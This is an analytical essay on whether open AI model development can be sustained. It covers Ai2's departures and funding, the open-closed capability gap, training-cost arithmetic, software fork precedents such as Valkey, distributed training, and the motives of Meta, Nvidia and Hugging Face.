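Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive since 2023, resigned in March 2026. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told the technology site GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on compute. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of charitable money. He also said that all programmes planned for 2026 were fully funded and that Farhadi had wanted to secure that before leaving.

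Farhadi went to Microsoft's Superintelligence team, and at least nine colleagues joined him there, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who had led the Olmo work. GeekWire describes the group as the core of the Olmo effort. Ai2 called it "a small number of departures" and said its mission was unchanged. Ten people out of about 200 is a small share, but the group had experience of training large models, which is rare. An open recipe records what its developers did but does not pass on all of their judgement about what to try next.

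The funder's plans may also have contributed. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the Fund for Science and Technology was replacing its general yearly support with grants for specific proposals, and that it would probably favour practical uses of AI over new foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. The fund's spokesperson responded that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same". Both accounts could be true, since a funder can make one part of Ai2's work much harder to pay for without changing its stated mission.

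The cost of large models could explain Farhadi's ambitions, the board's doubts and the fund's preferences, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered most. Microsoft's pay offers may also have played a part. But no commercial sponsor withdrew its money from Ai2. Nvidia and the National Science Foundation kept to their five-year commitment, while Ai2's largest philanthropic backer reportedly changed course. This case gives some reason to doubt that charitable money is safer than a company's.

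### What Ai2 still trains

Ai2 still trains Olmo models from scratch. In its account of a conference, Ai2 wrote on 9 October 2026 that the next Olmo was "now in pre-training". It will be a mixture of experts, like the largest K2 Horizon, and will combine attention, which can look up specific details in earlier text, with recurrence, which needs less memory because it keeps a compact running summary.

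Two other releases are consistent with this. Ai2 (2026) pre-trained Olmo Hybrid, an earlier model with the same combination, on 6 trillion tokens and published it in March. And in November it released Olmicro, a set of five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, together with their training data, code and 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as a modern successor to EleutherAI's Pythia, for researchers with little computing power. Training the smallest took about a day on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. The largest took about a week on 128, or

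128 × 24 × 7 ≈ 21,500 chip-hours.

At an assumed $5 an hour for these newer chips, the two runs cost about $1,000 and $108,000, which a university department could pay.

The next Olmo will be the first real test of whether Ai2 can still produce a competitive large model. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes new training software for models in the trillion-parameter range, which is one of the main systems behind the next Olmo. Training a model that large also requires enough chips, and Ai2 hasn't announced the next Olmo's size. In May, Ai2 brought a new Nvidia cluster online under the joint grant, and Iz Beltagy, one of the original Olmo researchers, came back to lead the team.

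Much of Ai2's other work has moved towards applications. Interim chief executive Peter Clark said on Ai2's website in May that open models "remain fundamental", but he also listed tools for scientists, robotics and the environment as priorities. Of nine news items Ai2 posted from August to November, six were about robots, climate, satellite data, cancer research or tools for scientists, and two were about building language models. News items are a crude measure of effort, since a single pre-training run can occupy many people for months and produce no news.

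Some of the newer releases start from other developers' models. On 1 December 2026, Ai2 announced DR Tulu 2, which searches the web and writes research reports. Ai2 made it by post-training a small Qwen model from Alibaba, according to Gigazine's *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場*. Ai2 says DR Tulu 2 matches the research ability of models about 100 times its size. Search fees alone had cost about $5,000 per training run for the previous version, so Ai2 kept training cheap by building a simulated web from pages it had collected in advance.

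Ai2 can still beat the largest companies at narrow tasks. Its Molmo 3 model, from 3 December, interprets images and has at most 8 billion parameters. In Ai2's tests, it judged distances in three-dimensional scenes correctly 76% of the time, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored below 60%, according to Enter.co's *Molmo 3, la IA que supera a Gemini y GPT-6*. Gemini did better than Molmo 3 at matching points between images and on some tests of outlining objects. Ai2 is also attempting a larger model, but the result is not yet known.

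### Who accounts for the four-month lag

Open AI might seem to be keeping up already if downloadable (open-weight) models trail closed ones by only about four months. In one of the two main ways to measure this lag, Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares the dates when closed and open-weight models reached the same level. The September 2026 edition of Mozilla's report gives Epoch's average gap as 8 points, or about four months. On 1 September it was 5 points.

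Mozilla's own figure of 4.4 months uses time horizons, which the research organisation METR measures. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to closed and open models and found that the closed models' horizon doubled every 5.5 months. A lag of *L* months then means that closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

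2^(*L* / 5.5).

With *L* = 4.4 months, the factor is 1.74. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind would have one of about 7 hours.

Mozilla also found that the open models' horizon doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the open models would catch up in about 11 months, but it would be rash to predict this because METR has measured few open models and Mozilla calls its method a simplified reproduction. A follower's quick progress can also slow once it has nothing left to copy.

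The lag varies by task, too. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 88.3 on a test of computer work done through a text terminal, against 88.8 for a leading OpenAI model. But in professional knowledge work, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. That gap means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Most of these scores come from the developers.

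The discussion so far has not covered open research bodies, so the next table sorts some of the best-known downloadable models by who made them. The sizes of the first two come from Snowflake (2026) and from Letem světem Applem's *Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Type of developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | Company | 2.8 trillion |
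| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | Company | 816 billion |
| K2 Horizon | IFM (United Arab Emirates) | State-backed research body | 375 billion |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | Company | 120 billion |
| Apertus | Two universities and a supercomputing centre (Switzerland) | Public research body | 70 billion |
| Olmo 3.1 | Ai2 (US) | Nonprofit | 32 billion |

Size is a poor measure of quality, but the models that keep the lag short clearly come from companies. Besides Moonshot, the strongest open developers include the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3. Mozilla also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

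A research body's own lag is much longer. One person estimated that Apertus was around two years behind at launch. This is only one person's judgement, but it is probably closer to a typical research body's lag than four months is.

K2 Horizon may be an exception, if independent tests confirm its developer's results. That would weaken the claim that only companies can stay close to the leading open models, but it would not help a body that depends on donations and has no funding from a rich state.

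### Whether following is cheaper than leading

Defenders of a smaller budget fairly reply that a follower can reach a given level for much less than the leader paid, because training methods improve every year and developers publish many of them. Octave Klaba, chief executive of the French cloud company OVHcloud, claims that training costs have fallen twentyfold in three years and that a company can now make its own models at a profit, according to ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*.

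Klaba was promoting his company's first model at the time, and his example is less impressive than his claim. Olala mini is small, with 7 billion parameters, and uses only about 1 billion of them per token. Lautier writes in *OVHcloud sort Olala, une IA open source* that public bodies contributed computing time worth €7 million on three European supercomputers. Lautier also points out that OVHcloud announced the model without test scores and that its first customer, the search engine Qwant, has ties to Klaba.

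There is better evidence of efficiency gains at Ai2. Olmo Hybrid matched the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on a broad test of knowledge with 49% fewer training tokens. Ai2 could process tokens as fast as before, so reaching that score took roughly half the computation, only a few months after Olmo 3's release. Olmicro's largest model nearly equalled SmolLM3, a rival of similar size, after training on less than half as many tokens.

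But leaders become more efficient as well, and spend the savings on better models. Suppose that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor *g* each year, while the cost of reaching any fixed level falls by a factor *e*. A developer who reaches the leader's level *L* years later than the leader did pays only this share of what the leader is paying now:

1 / (*g* × *e*)^*L*.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of final runs for the largest models had grown by about 2.4 times a year since 2016. Klaba's twentyfold fall in three years, taken at face value, is a fall of about 2.7 times a year. The table uses both rates and an assumed current cost of $500 million for the leader's final run.

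| Distance behind the leader | Share of the leader's cost | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 54% | $268 million |
| 1 year | 15% | $77 million |
| 2 years | 2.4% | $12 million |

On these assumptions, staying two years behind the leading labs is very cheap, but a nonprofit could hardly afford to stay four months behind any more than it could afford to lead. Ai2's $30.4 million a year would be enough to stay about 18 months behind if Ai2 spent all of it on one final training run and needed no experiments. These numbers depend heavily on the two rates, and Klaba's rate is a vendor's claim. Faster efficiency gains would help followers more.

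The leader's cost grows 2.4 times a year, so the cost of staying exactly one year behind grows just as fast, from $77 million to about $184 million a year later. With its budget fixed at $30.4 million a year, Ai2 would fall another five or six months behind each year. Efficiency gains reduce what a follower has to pay at any moment, but to hold its position it still needs growing funding, which a five-year grant of a fixed size doesn't provide.

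Published methods also save a follower money by sparing it the experiments. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran et al., 2026) describes how a Google team retrained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from scratch on Google's own chips. The team used Ai2's published data, code and settings, and matched the original on tests that the model had not seen in training. If development takes 82% of the chip time, a developer who can follow such a recipe avoids most of the cost. In this case, though, one of the richest companies in the world was following a nonprofit.

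An open body that follows the frontier rarely has a recipe like that, because the companies ahead of it keep theirs secret. It can still learn from their models. Ai2 trained the standard and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 partly on the outputs of leading open and closed models, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. But companies could stop releasing their weights. Klaba gave this as a reason for training Olala, saying OVHcloud couldn't simply rely on "the generosity of certain labs" to keep sharing their models.

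## Whether the software precedent holds for training AI models

When a company stops sharing an open-source program, its users can copy the last open version and carry on without it. The case for commercial sponsors assumes that open AI has much the same protection, because its third premise is that AI is like software in the relevant ways. A database program and a large model differ on at least five points:

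| | Database program | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | Thousands of small, separate changes | One training run, which a small team controls |
| Timing of the cost | Salaries, month by month | Mostly before release, and again for each generation |
| Value of old work | Most code carries over to the next version | Data and code carry over, but most weights don't |
| Repairs | A user can find and change the faulty lines | A user can retrain the model, but there are no faulty lines to change |
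| Forking | Needs programmers | Also needs chips for the next training run |

The right-hand column applies mainly to pre-training. Much of the other work that goes into AI is closer to ordinary software.

### How Redis became Valkey

Redis is a database that keeps its contents in a computer's memory so websites can read them quickly. Its licence let anyone use, change and sell it, and in 2018 the company that owns it, also called Redis, wrote that this licence would never change. On 20 March 2024 the company replaced it with two stricter licences. It complained that cloud providers were profiting from the program while the company struggled to sustain its own business.

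Eight days later the Linux Foundation (2024) announced a fork called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap. These companies contributed mainly by letting their employees work on it. Dawn Foster, who studies the health of open-source projects, counted 29 people at ten organisations who made at least five changes to Valkey in its first six months (*The New Dynamics of Open Source*, 2024). Thirteen of them worked for Amazon. Over the full first year the count reached 52 people at 13 companies (Foster, *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*, 2026).

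Valkey could start so quickly because many of these people already knew the code. Of the first 29, 18 had worked on Redis. In the year before the licence change, 12 regular contributors from outside the company made 54% of the changes to Redis, and the company's own regular contributors made 28%. In the six months after the licence change, no outsider made five or more changes.

The fork was also cheap. Suppose that all 29 people had worked on Valkey full-time and cost their employers $200,000 a year each, which surely overstates the effort. The total would have been

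29 × $200,000 = $5.8 million a year,

divided among ten organisations. Nobody had to raise a large sum before the work began, and Valkey was useful from the first day because it was the last open version of Redis under another name.

Two years later, Valkey is doing well. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that developers had made slightly more changes to it than to Redis in all but two months of the previous year, and that it showed no sign of the decline that usually follows a fork. AWS's *Valkey turns two* claims that Valkey is developing at nearly twice the pace of Redis, measured by contributors and accepted changes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells Valkey as a service, so RedMonk's lower figure is probably more reliable, although Amazon and Google are RedMonk's clients. More than ten cloud services now offer Valkey. In May 2025, Redis began offering an open-source licence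 again.

Valkey's developers broke away from one company's control with the help of several much larger companies. The fork made them less dependent on a single sponsor, but they still need sponsors, and Amazon still has more contributors to the project than any other company.

Other forks have managed without the original developers. In August 2023 HashiCorp changed the licence of Terraform, a program for setting up cloud servers, and about six weeks later the Linux Foundation (2023) announced a fork called OpenTofu. None of the 31 people who contributed regularly in its first year had worked on Terraform. More than 100 companies had signed a manifesto against the new licence, but the regular contributors came from only 11 organisations, and one company, Spacelift, wrote more than half of the added code.

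Most licence changes don't lead to a lasting fork. By late 2024, Foster knew of about 18 projects that companies had moved to non-open-source licences since 2018, but only five sustained forks. MongoDB, the database whose licence change began this wave, never had one. A fork seems to need companies whose business would suffer without it.

### What happens to a model when its sponsor stops

If a company releases an open model under a permissive licence and then gives up on AI, anyone can keep running the weights, which will answer questions as well in two years as they do today. A two-year-old copy of Redis would also still work and would mainly need security fixes, but a two-year-old language model has to compete with much better ones.

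Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A model that starts *g* points behind the frontier and never changes will be

*g* + 14 × *t*

points behind after *t* years. The table starts from the average gap of 8 points that Epoch AI reports for the best open-weight models. The last column gives the actual gap for Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024 with a score of 129.0.

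| Time since release | Projected gap, starting 8 points behind | Actual gap for Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 8 points | 1 point |
| 12 months | 22 points | 18.5 points |
| 24 months | 36 points | 33.5 points |

The gap between Llama and the frontier grew by 32.5 points in two years, slightly more than the 28 points the trend predicts. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart.

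Llama's users could avoid this by switching models. By April 2026 they could download Google's Gemma 4, which scores 142.4 with 31 billion parameters, a thirteenth as many as the largest Llama. People who only want a good free model therefore lose little when one company stops releasing its models, as long as others continue. The free models available may be weaker in particular fields. On cyber tasks, for example, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

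The abandoned model is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to continue it. But the table assumes that nobody trains the model further, so it is too pessimistic about what a fork could do. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and continued training the same weights for about a year, with more text and several new rounds of post-training. Epoch AI's scores for this line rose 13.4 points in just over 11 months, from 133.1 for V3 to 146.5 for V3.2, released in December 2025. The frontier gained 10.4 points over the same period.

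A team that forks a strong open model could therefore keep up for a while without a new base model, though it would probably find this harder than DeepSeek did. Part of DeepSeek's gain came from teaching the model to reason step by step, which newer models can usually do already. DeepSeek also had V3's training data, code and developers. A team forking another group's model would lack the original developers, and would have the data and code only if the model was fully open. Full openness thus gives an open body some protection if a sponsor leaves.

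Eventually the fork needs a new base model. The chip time for Olmo 3, a family of models well behind the frontier, would cost about $16.7 million at rental prices, nearly three times the deliberately high estimate for a year of Valkey. Losing backers may also do more harm. If two of Valkey's backers leave, the others still have a working database, but if backers leave halfway through a training run, the others may have only an unfinished model.

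### What the developers of open models share

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Ding and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how open-model developers divide their work. It draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. Their organizations included the National Library of Norway, companies such as Meta and Ant Group, research institutes such as Ai2, and grassroots groups such as EleutherAI and Masakhane, which works on African languages.

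The researchers looked for projects that already worked with outsiders, so their sample probably makes collaboration look more common than it is. One of the four researchers also works for Hugging Face, which is among the 14 projects. The interviews are still useful for finding out which kinds of work people can share and what stops them from sharing it.

Pre-training was the hardest to share. An Ai2 developer said organisations treat their methods as a "very closely guarded secret", and that even willing partners have to agree on a collaboration before the experiments start, because collaborating changes how they run them. A developer at SpeakLeash, a Polish nonprofit, said its internal team did most of the training because few people in Poland had the skills, and that involving 300 people would be very inefficient. BigScience had more than 1,000 contributors to BLOOM, from 250 organisations,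 but split them into small groups by expertise. Post-training also remained mostly inside each organisation.

Software was much easier to share. Most developers train models with PyTorch, and many run the finished models with vLLM, a free program that began at the University of California, Berkeley. People can improve these libraries one change at a time, and each improvement helps every model that uses them. Ai2 and another laboratory, Answer.AI, each found a fault in the way PyTorch shuffled numbers. An Ai2 developer recalled that PyTorch's developers fixed it about 48 hours after Answer.AI described it in a technical report.

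Companies contribute to AI libraries for the same reasons they contribute to Linux. Intel and AMD have worked on GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's training library, because they want it to run well on their chips. SynthLabs, a start-up, added a post-training method that it had first written for itself. But fewer people are able to contribute to these libraries than to most software. EleutherAI's developer recalled two volunteers who had added support for mixtures of experts, and said such contributions were rare because they took uncommon skills and a huge amount of work.

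Publishing the code doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, either. The National Library of Norway released all the code it had written to train a speech model, and the code's developer thought two to four people had built on it. Making the code general enough for others would have taken staff the library didn't have. An institute like Ai2, which maintains its Olmo-core training software for outsiders as well as itself, has to pay for that extra work.

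Evaluations are perhaps the easiest part of AI development to divide among many contributors. Each test can be written separately, and its author needs to know the subject more than how to train a model. A researcher who adds a test to EleutherAI's library, the LM Evaluation Harness, can immediately run it on all the models the library supports. Developers have a strong reason to share tests, since none could write enough alone and customers are more likely to trust a comparison that everyone uses.

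Many people can help with datasets too, including people who know nothing about training models. Volunteers around the world checked the quality of text in their own languages for Hugging Face's FineWeb 2, and SpeakLeash received more than 60,000 responses to a survey on whether pieces of text were toxic. A good dataset can also spread quickly. Outside developers used one from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to train more than 130 models within three months of its release.

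Funding for open datasets suffers from the same free-riding that left OpenSSL short of money. The Norwegian library's developer said that everybody wants to train models and nobody wants to do the data work, which is slow and boring. Organisations that have paid for this work often keep the resulting datasets to themselves, and copyright may prevent them from publishing even if they want to.

Fine-tuning needs few resources and no permission beyond the licence. Masakhane's developer described a version of Llama adapted to 20 African languages, which did better than the original on a multilingual test of knowledge. Users of a program might have sent such improvements back to the main project, but groups that fine-tune a model usually end up with their own versions, because combining separately trained sets of weights is much less reliable than combining changes to a program. The groups also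 tend to move on when a better base model appears. Ant Group's developer said that many open AI projects last only a month or two.

The same difficulty affects repairs. OpenSSL's developers could fix Heartbleed by adding a missing check, but a model's faults can involve billions of numbers. Some models fail in strange but repeatable ways when they read certain rare fragments of text. Outside researchers traced many of these failures to fragments that the models had hardly seen in training. They could confirm this more easily when the developer had published the training data. Ai2 used the finding to improve its later models. Outsiders could diagnose the fault, but a thorough repair had to wait for the developer's next training run.

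Tan and colleagues also warn that volunteers' tests, tools and datasets help companies that keep their models closed and may have little commitment to openness. This gives those companies a reason to help maintain the shared libraries, as it does with Linux. But because closed models benefit too, improving these shared resources does not necessarily narrow the gap between open and closed models.

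### Dividing the training run itself

The software precedent would be much stronger if many contributors could lend chips to one training run. The main obstacle is the speed of communication between chips. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process some of the text and then combine their adjustments to the model's weights after every step. Inside a data centre they do this over fast cables, but over the internet they would spend nearly all their time waiting for each other's adjustments.

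Researchers get around this by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that the start-up Prime Intellect and its partners released in November 2024, used this method. The sites averaged their changes every 100 steps and sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32, so they had to send

100 × (32 / 8) = 400

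times less data. Thirty contributors on three continents supplied the chips, with up to 14 servers working at once. Each server had eight H100s, which would cost about $16 an hour to rent at $2 per chip. A medium-sized company or a university could afford to lend one for a few weeks.

INTELLECT-1 scores 100.2 on Epoch AI's index, while Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, a slightly smaller model from the same year, scores 115.4. That is a large gap, but Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while INTELLECT-1 was trained on only 1 trillion. By the usual rule of thumb for pre-training, training Llama took 12 times as much computation.

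Meta's original LLaMA-13B is a fairer comparison because it was also trained on 1 trillion tokens. Its score of 99.9 is almost the same as INTELLECT-1's, although Meta trained it in one place, so splitting up the training doesn't seem to have done much harm. The evidence is weak, however, because the scores have wide margins of error. INTELLECT-1's developers could also use methods and data from almost two years later, so they might have expected to do better than LLaMA-13B.

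The largest run of this kind reported by March 2026 was Covenant-72B, from the company Covenant AI. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join and leave freely, and they earned cryptocurrency for useful work, so they were not simply volunteers. In the company's own tests, the model roughly matched Llama 2-70B, which Meta had trained centrally and released in July 2023. Epoch AI gives Llama 2-70B a score of 113.6, about 49 points below the best model of June 2026.

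Covenant-72B took around 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train. Apertus 70B, which is well behind the frontier, took about 13 times as many. Training over the internet has grown quickly and seems to work technically, but it spreads the cost among more people without reducing it, and a small team still has to choose the data and the design. Nobody has yet trained a model this way that a user would prefer to companies' best free models.

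The software precedent therefore holds well for libraries and evaluations, where companies can contribute a little at a time and the results stay useful for years. It holds only partly for datasets, which attract many contributors but few funders, and for fine-tuning, which is cheap but depends on somebody else's base model. It mostly fails for pre-training, because whoever takes over a series of models must soon pay for a whole training run, whereas other companies can replace a library's departing sponsor one salary at a time.

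## What companies did when their interests changed

Open AI work is expensive to take over when a sponsor leaves, so it matters how long a company's support is likely to last. The record so far is short. Meta closed its main series of models in 2026 and then partly reopened it. Nvidia planned to spend billions of dollars on open models and agreed to buy the main website for sharing them. Amazon published a large model after selling its earlier ones only through its own cloud. Nearly all of this money went to models or businesses that the companies own or will own. They give far less to independent research bodies, and a company could easily continue one kind of support while dropping the other.

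### Meta's conditions

Meta began releasing its Llama models in 2023, and from the second version it let companies use them commercially. Firms with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a separate licence, a restriction that mainly affected Meta's largest rivals. In a July 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained that giving the models away cost Meta no revenue because it doesn't sell access to them. He also didn't want Meta's products to depend on another company's closed model, as its phone apps depend on Apple.

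In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would go on open-sourcing its models only "as long as it's helping us", according to CB Insights' *Double duty* (2025). This is the condition Δπ > *c*, and Meta alone judges Δπ. In July 2025 he added a second condition, writing that more powerful systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Outsiders can't easily check either condition, because only Meta knows what Llama brought in and what its unreleased models can do.

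By then Meta's position had weakened. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta had built an expensive new AI team under Alexandr Wang. Lambert gives a more general reason for such a shift in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*: publishing its best models takes money and attention that a company could spend on products that already earn revenue, and the sacrifice grows as training becomes more expensive. The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*. Meta did not release the weights.

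Meta soon returned to open weights. According to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, it released Muse Glimmer for anyone to download on 10 August, and Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models. Meta has also published Muse Spark Open. Its reasons for returning are less clear than its reasons for leaving. Its business had not changed much in four months, but Chinese companies dominated open models by then, and Meta may have concluded that it was losing influence by staying away.

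People who had downloaded Llama could keep using it throughout. But 16 months passed between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the frontier moved in that time by roughly

14 × 16 / 12 ≈ 19 points.

A business could switch from Llama to Qwen or Gemma, but a laboratory that had built its experiments around Llama had to repeat some of them on another base model or keep using an ageing one. Although Meta did not withdraw the models it had released, nobody could have planned a research programme that depended on the arrival of its next open model.

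### Why Nvidia spends billions on open models

Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. The figure comes from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and executives confirmed the plan to WIRED, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. Models tuned for Nvidia's chips keep developers buying those chips and give customers an alternative to Chinese models, which may come to run best on Chinese hardware. DeepSeek, for example, had reportedly trained a new model entirely on Huawei chips. Nvidia also uses large training runs to test its data centres and plan future hardware, vice president Kari Briski told WIRED.

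Testing its computers gives Nvidia a reason to train models but not to publish them, since an unpublished model would test the computers just as well. In *After Jensen Huang’s exit, what lies ahead for Nvidia’s open-source AI ambitions?*, Jose quotes Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, making a broader argument for openness, that research is hard if everything is proprietary. But the commercial reason to publish is that free models help sell Nvidia's chips.

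Nvidia can easily afford the plan. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. Four such quarters would bring in $430.4 billion, so an average year of the plan costs

$5.2 billion / $430.4 billion ≈ 1.2%

of that revenue, which is what the data-centre business takes in every four to five days. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8%. By the earlier condition, *c* / *m*, the plan pays for itself if it brings in extra sales of

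$5.2 billion / 0.748 ≈ $7.0 billion

a year, an increase of about 1.6%.

That is a low threshold, and sales Nvidia would otherwise have lost to other chip makers count towards it. Most of the gain would probably come from customers other than the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres and increasingly design their own chips. Nvidia's other data-centre customers bought $47.5 billion of its products in the quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. At that rate, the required $7.0 billion is less than 4% of a year's sales to them.

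Outsiders can't easily tell whether free models bring in that much. If Nvidia already sells every chip it can make, free models cannot raise its sales this year, and the return has to come later, when customers have more choice. The spending would also be harder to justify if Nvidia's business weakened. If its data-centre revenue halved and its margin fell to 40%, the plan would need $13 billion of extra sales, or about 6% of the smaller total.

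The $26 billion is for Nvidia's own models, but it has also committed money to other companies and to one research body.

| Commitment | Sum | What Nvidia gets |
|---|---|---|
| Its own open models | $26 billion over five years | Models that run well on its chips, and a test of its hardware |
| Hugging Face | $12.93 billion | The main website for sharing open models |
| Poolside | $6 billion | A licence to the start-up's technology |
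| Joint grant to Ai2 | $152 million over five years, shared with the National Science Foundation | Open models for science that use its chips |

Poolside makes AI coding tools. Its licence to Nvidia is nonexclusive, according to Jolyen, in *Jensen Huang’s Resignation Raises Questions Over Nvidia’s Open AI Strategy*, so Poolside can sell the same technology to others. Nvidia presented the deal in August 2026 as support for an open American AI ecosystem, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. If the $6 billion comes out of the five-year plan, it takes 23% of that plan's total. But a licence to use technology doesn't by itself oblige either company to publish a model.

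Nvidia has also put billions into other developers of open models, including Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, so that they can keep affording its chips, The Indian Express (2026) reports. These investments cost Nvidia less than the amount it puts in. If a start-up spends $100 million of Nvidia's money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia gets all the cash back, and at its average margin the chips cost about $25 million to make. Chips that Nvidia donates to a university or nonprofit also cost it only what it spends making them, unless it could have sold them to someone else, in which case the gift costs it the full price.

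Ai2's grant is tiny by comparison. Even if Nvidia had paid for all of it, $30.4 million a year would be 0.6% of $5.2 billion, and Nvidia's data-centre business takes in $30.4 million in under 40 minutes. Nvidia is therefore unlikely to stop funding it because of the cost. But a grant this small also does little for Nvidia's sales, so a manager could let it lapse after five years without a strong reason.

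### Why Nvidia might pull back

Lambert thinks Nvidia is best placed to support open models in the near term, but in Interconnects he gives three reasons why it might stop. One is that its Nemotron models could succeed so well that they compete with its biggest customers. Hyperscalers accounted for 56% of its data-centre revenue in the October quarter, and some of them sell their own models. Nvidia may therefore want Nemotron to be good enough to attract new customers without alarming existing ones. If so, it might not pay for an open model at the frontier.

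Nvidia could also lose the profits that pay for the models. In Lambert's example, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other leading labs are so valuable by 2031 that they build their own chips. This seems the most likely of his three reasons, because Google already does this and the Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are working on it with the chip maker Broadcom. But if Nvidia lost its largest customers, it might have a stronger motive to support open AI, even with less money to do so, because it would need smaller customers more and open models are one way it attracts them.

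Finally, Nvidia could do better than it expected and keep its chips to build a superintelligent model with closed weights. This is much more speculative, but OpenAI and Meta both moved from publishing models to withholding their best ones. Two of Lambert's three reasons involve Nvidia succeeding, so a research body can't assume its funding is safe as long as its sponsor is doing well.

Some people feared that Nvidia's support depended on Huang personally. He resigned on 12 November 2026 over a personal scandal, and the Financial Times warned that his departure could weaken open models and strengthen OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Five days later the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that Nvidia remained committed to open models and to its plans for Hugging Face, according to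 IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026). On 23 November Nvidia announced that Huang was back. Days earlier, the chair had said the board did not intend to reinstate him, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*.

This was a weak test, because an interim chief executive has little reason to overturn a strategy in 11 days. Still, Nvidia had the same commercial reasons to support open models without Huang, and Kress's statement is what one would expect if those reasons mattered more than Huang's enthusiasm.

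### Hugging Face's change of mind

Hugging Face had good reason to keep its distance from Nvidia, because its website serves developers who use every kind of chip. In 2025 it turned down a $500 million Nvidia investment that would have valued it at $7 billion (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*) and given Nvidia about 7% of the company. Hugging Face reportedly feared that such a powerful investor could influence its later decisions (Alliancy, *L’open source peut-il rester souverain sous la coupe de Nvidia ?*). Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

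On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy all of Hugging Face. Delangue had approached Huang that summer, and told CNBC that the company needed more resources, scale and visibility, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. The price may also have been a reason to sell. About $11.9 billion goes to investors and up to $1 billion is for keeping staff, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. The investors' share alone is 70% more than the valuation Hugging Face had rejected.

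If Delangue worried about Nvidia's influence when it wanted 7% of Hugging Face, he should worry more about it as the sole owner. He may have decided that Hugging Face could no longer grow as much as it needed to on its own, or he may trust Nvidia's assurances. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would accept open models from every developer, keep supporting other companies' clouds and chips, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia also told the SEC that the platform would stay open, according to Alliancy. That filing carries more weight than a blog post because companies can face penalties for misleading investors. But it describes Nvidia's plans, which the company could change later even if it was honest about them when it filed.

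The promises still leave Nvidia a lot of freedom. The Indian Express reports a concern that Nvidia could make models on Hugging Face run fastest on its own chips. It could do this without breaking its promises by improving support for its chips sooner than for anyone else's, much as its engineers did in llama.cpp. Rival chip makers use the site to test and tune their products, and they may now be less willing to rely on it.

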